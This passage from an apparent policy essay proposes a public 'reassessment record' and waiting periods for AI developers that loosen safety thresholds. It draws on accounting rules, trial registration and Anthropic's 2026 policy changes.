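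The auditor's letter has weaknesses. The company pays the auditor, and a method can be preferable and also happen to raise profit. But investors who see the figures under both methods can work out what the company gained from the change, whatever its motive was.

### Registered outcomes in medical trials

A clinical trial measures outcomes, such as deaths within a year or days in hospital. If researchers measure 20 unrelated outcomes for a useless drug, and each has a 5 per cent chance of looking like a success by luck, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will. Researchers therefore register their outcomes before the trial starts. They may change the outcomes later, but under CONSORT, the main guidelines on reporting trials, they must declare the changes and give reasons.

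Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, tested whether leading journals make researchers report the outcomes they planned or declare any switch. They compared the articles on all 67 trials that five journals published over six weeks in late 2015 with the plan or registry entry from before each trial began. If the researchers had declared a switch, the team counted the outcome as correctly reported. If it found undeclared discrepancies, it sent the journal a letter of correction.

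| Journal | Trials | Trials needing a correction | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 67 | 58 | 23 |

The articles correctly reported 76 per cent of the registered main outcomes and 55 per cent of the secondary ones. They also contained 365 outcomes that the researchers had added without declaring them as new. *The Lancet* took 150 days on average to publish a letter.

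All five journals appeared on CONSORT's list of supporters, but the *New England Journal of Medicine* said it had never required authors to comply. It added that any interested reader could compare the article with the registered plan. Goldacre and colleagues found that this took one to seven hours per trial. *JAMA* said errors in a registry were more a matter for the people who run it. Editors at *Annals* replied that registration "is not an altar at which to worship" and that registered outcomes can be wrong. They can, but CONSORT already allows for this by letting authors change outcomes if they declare the change.

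The study didn't examine motives, and an undeclared switch can be innocent. Goldacre and colleagues cite an earlier review in which eight studies had checked which results the switching favoured, and it favoured statistically significant ones in about half the trials. Their study also covers only five journals and six weeks. But it shows that even prestigious institutions with a public rule and a public registry may not check for breaches, and may refuse to print a correction when an outsider finds one. A company's change log could fail in the same way if no one has both the time to check it and the power to make the company answer.

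### A reassessment record

No law or company policy requires the record proposed here. It combines parts of existing rules in a new way so that an outsider could apply the tests for evidence and pressure.

| Part | What the organisation writes down | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Old and new text side by side | Anthropic's marked-up copies of its policy |
| What moved | The definition, test, safeguard, finding or decision-maker | The five ways to let Heron ship, and FASB's categories |
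| Evidence | Each item, and when the organisation learned of it | The EU's demand for reasons newer than the original decision |
| Reversal | Results that would undo the change | Trial registration |
| Both rules | Findings for current models under the old and new rules | FASB's recalculated accounts |
| Interests | Releases, sales and negotiations that the change affects | The timing test, and courts' attention to the order of events |
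| People | Who proposed, approved and opposed the change, and why | The administrative record in American courts |
| Outside opinion | A reviewer's view of the change and of anything kept secret | The auditor's letter, and Anthropic's rules for outside reviews |

Outsiders can later check the developer's actions against the entry on reversal. Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model that scored 64 against a limit of 60, raises the limit to 65 after a trial in which novices gained nothing from a model that scored 65. In the entry, it could commit to restoring the old limit if a trial of at least the same size finds a clear benefit from a model scoring below 65. If such a trial appears and the limit stays at 65, the developer has failed the symmetry test by its own standard.

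The entry on people would show whether the person who wanted the launch also approved the change. Company frameworks are often unclear about this. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks and gave seven of them zero for involving internal auditors. They also found it unclear who makes the final decision or has a veto.

In the entry on both rules, the organisation should always include the original rule as well as the one it is replacing. Otherwise it could move a threshold a long way without appearing to change a finding. In the Heron example, the developer raises its limit three times, each time before a model reaches it.

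| Change | Old limit | New limit | Best model's score | Finding under old and new limits | Finding under the original limit of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 64 | 58 | Below both | Below |
| Second | 64 | 68 | 63 | Below both | Above |
| Third | 68 | 72 | 67 | Below both | Above |

Reporting under both rules takes little work when a pass mark changes, because the scores already exist. It is harder when the finding rests on an overall judgement. In that case, the committee could write down its finding under the old rule before voting on the new one, so that the new rule doesn't influence how members remember the old one. Sometimes the comparison would be impossible, for example if it needed a new year-long laboratory trial. FASB excuses companies that can't recalculate despite every reasonable effort, or that can't separate what they knew at the time from hindsight, but requires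 them to explain why.

In FASB's terms, Anthropic corrected an error when, in August 2026, it downgraded its February assessment of chemical and biological risk. The gap in its filters that led to the downgrade affected 133 million exchanges with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

### A waiting period and an emergency route

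Anthropic promises to publish a new version of its policy no later than the day it takes effect, so the company can loosen a threshold and apply it to a nearly finished model on the same day. A waiting period would prevent this. For example, a loosened threshold might apply only to models that enter testing at least 90 days after the organisation publishes the change, and a model already in testing would have to satisfy both the old rule and the new one.

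If Heron's developer then raised the limit to 70 after learning that Heron had scored 64, Heron would still need the stricter safeguards, and the new limit would apply only to later models. Under this rule, Anthropic could have narrowed its promise about insiders eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, but Opus 4 would have had to meet the broader promise. Tighter thresholds could apply at once, because delaying them might expose people to danger.

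A waiting period would sometimes hold back a harmless model because the old threshold was wrong. Mowshowitz thinks that is worth accepting. He writes that companies should be able to loosen their rules on good evidence, but that the standard of evidence should be much higher when a decision is pending, because people rushing towards a release will find rationalisations. FASB imposes a similar delay on companies that want to change their accounting method in the middle of a financial year but can't recalculate the earlier quarters. They must wait until a later year begins.

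The definition of testing matters more than the number of days, because a company might put off its official tests until it had changed the rule. To prevent this, the days could be counted from the first test for a dangerous capability or the end of the model's main training, whichever comes first. A company that expects a strong model could still change a threshold well in advance, but only before it knew the model's score.

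Some changes can't wait. During an epidemic, for example, vaccine researchers might need a model that is restricted under an old threshold. An emergency route could let the organisation act at once, publish its record within two weeks and get an outside review within two months. The change would lapse unless the organisation confirmed it after considering the review. The same route would suit sudden restrictions such as the June order against Anthropic's models, for which the government never published its evidence.

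The organisation would have to define an emergency beforehand. The European Commission's rules did not define one, and its officials used urgency to skip impact assessments. A threat to life or an attack in progress could qualify, but a rival's launch would not, since rivals launch models often.

### Companies, export authorities and regulators

A company's entry on interests would cover planned releases, large contracts, funding rounds and share sales. An export authority would list fees, trade talks and pending licence applications. For the H200 chip, the Commerce Department would have had to list the 25 per cent fee, name both products that its new limits allowed, and record whether any other agency objected.

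Much of an export record would have to stay secret. The government could give the full version to the congressional committees that can already demand licensing information, and use a public version to disclose whether its estimate of the danger had risen, fallen or stayed the same. If it had disclosed this about the supercomputer risk when it released the H20 for export in July 2025, the public would have learned a good deal, and China would have learned very little about which chips to buy.

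For a regulator such as the European Commission, the entry on both rules would cover a whole class of systems. It would state how many systems leave the class or gain extra time, and the expected harm and savings. The entry on interests would name the companies and governments that asked for each change. Lawmakers may accept more risk without new evidence, so their entry on evidence could honestly read "none; we have decided to tolerate more risk".

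When evidence is too sensitive to publish, a trusted reviewer could hold it. Anthropic's rules for outside reviews of its risk reports offer a model. Reviewers see everything except what the company must withhold to comply with the law or protect a legal right. They then publish their view of whether the redactions are justified and whether any redaction affects a disagreement they have with the company. Reviewers cannot have a relative, partner or housemate who works at Anthropic.

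Anthropic's rules for external review would need to cover revisions of its policy as well as risk reports. Since July 2026, Anthropic may also split a report among several reviewers. When a threshold changes, at least one reviewer should see the whole record, because someone who sees only the test results can't compare their dates with the launch schedule. That reviewer should also keep earlier versions of its opinion and list the differences between them, as METR did for Anthropic's February report.

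A reviewer who arrives a year later also needs to know that nobody has altered the evidence. On the day of the decision, the organisation could publish a cryptographic hash of the secret file, a short string of characters calculated from its contents. Changing even one word of the file would produce a different string. A matching hash would prove that the file existed by that date and had not changed since, but not that it was complete or truthful.

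### The July 2026 rewording as a test case

In July 2026 Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated AI research so that AI help would no longer count if it only offset a slowdown. Public documents provide about half of the record an outsider would need to audit this change.

| Part | What is public | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The April and July texts | Complete |
| What moved | The definition | Complete |
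| Evidence | A fault in the April wording that had "come up in discussion"; no date | Partial |
| Reversal | Nothing | Blank |
| Both rules | An August finding that the threshold was not met, without separate results for each wording | Partial |
| Interests | A planned share sale and an unreleased model, neither of which the log mentions | Partial |
| People | The officers who propose changes and the board that approves them; no votes or objections | Partial |
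| Outside opinion | No review of the change itself | Blank |

Results under both wordings would be especially useful. Anthropic put the acceleration at less than double in August, so the July change in wording probably didn't affect its finding that the threshold was unmet. But METR's estimate of 1.97 was only just below double, and the April wording also counted acceleration that Anthropic expected but had not yet seen. Anthropic could largely settle whether the change mattered by publishing its estimates for both baselines, with their margins of error.

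The record would also have to show how the company decides what caused a speed-up. According to *Autonomy Threat Models*, hugobowne's notes on the safety document for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated in April that its models' abilities were improving 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before but attributed this to human research. Most of that range is above two, so the finding depended more on the explanation than on the measurement. A complete record would include the evidence for that explanation and the date Anthropic adopted it.

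The unreleased model is known as Model 2, and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic does not plan to release it. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5. The August report describes the company's position on 15 July, a week after the rewording, so Anthropic was probably already testing Model 2 when it changed the threshold. A waiting period would have required Anthropic to judge Model 2 by both wordings. The waiting period would need to cover internal use, since a model can speed up research without being released.

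A different finding could have required a full outside review of the August report. METR reviewed parts of the report anyway, but not the decision to reword the threshold. Mowshowitz found the new wording harder to parse but acceptable, which is a useful opinion, though he had no access to the internal discussion. The rewording still looks like it fixed a real mistake, but with so much of the record missing, outsiders can't rule out that someone also wanted to keep Model 2 below the threshold.

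### Objections

Some of the evidence would be dangerous to publish, but most of the record is wording, dates, names and findings, which would be of little use to an attacker. Launch plans and trade negotiations are sensitive only for a limited time, so the organisation could show them to the reviewer immediately and to the public after the launch or the deal. The hardest case is a sensitive number, such as a precise measure of acceleration, because the public would have to rely on the reviewer's word for it.

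The record would also take time to write, especially for a company that revises its policy as often as Anthropic does. FASB exempts immaterial changes, and Whitehouse (2014) reported that the SEC's staff stopped asking for an auditor's letter when a company only moves the date of one annual test. A full record could likewise be mandatory only when a change loosens a rule and affects a finding, a required safeguard or the power to block a release. A small tightening or a corrected typo would need one line. Anthropic's August risk report runs to 186 pages, so a few more on a changed threshold would be a small addition. The record doesn't require new experiments, which would take far more time.

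Organisations would probably learn to write reasons that pass the tests, and they might sincerely believe them. Written reasons therefore deserve less weight than entries that others can check, such as dates, scores under both rules and launches affected. A company could still evade scrutiny by promising to reverse a change only after an event it never expects, or by discouraging staff from putting objections in writing. A reviewer could ask how likely the company thinks the event is, and could interview staff privately. Someone would also need the power to penalise false or missing entries, or the record might work no better than the medical journals' rules.

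The most serious objection to requiring such a record is that companies would respond by promising less, since a company with no specific threshold would have nothing to reassess. Anthropic cut back its commitments in February 2026 even though nobody required such a record. Companies might also keep a bad threshold to avoid the trouble of changing it.

FASB's accounting rules partly address the worry about bad thresholds. When a company adopts certain methods of spreading a machine's cost over its life, it can plan to switch to a simpler method at a set point. It then doesn't have to justify the switch later as a change of method. A developer could similarly announce that its first threshold is deliberately cautious and state which results would let it loosen the threshold, and by how much. If those results arrived, it could make the change with a short record and no waiting period. This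 would reward companies for explaining their safety margins before they know which model will benefit.

That would not help with a company that avoids specific thresholds. California law already makes large developers describe their thresholds, but it lets them be vague. Lawmakers could require a specific threshold for each of a few dangers, such as biological weapons and automated research, and let developers choose where to set it. Similarly, a listed company can choose among accepted methods of valuing its inventory, but it must use one of them and follow the rules for changing it.
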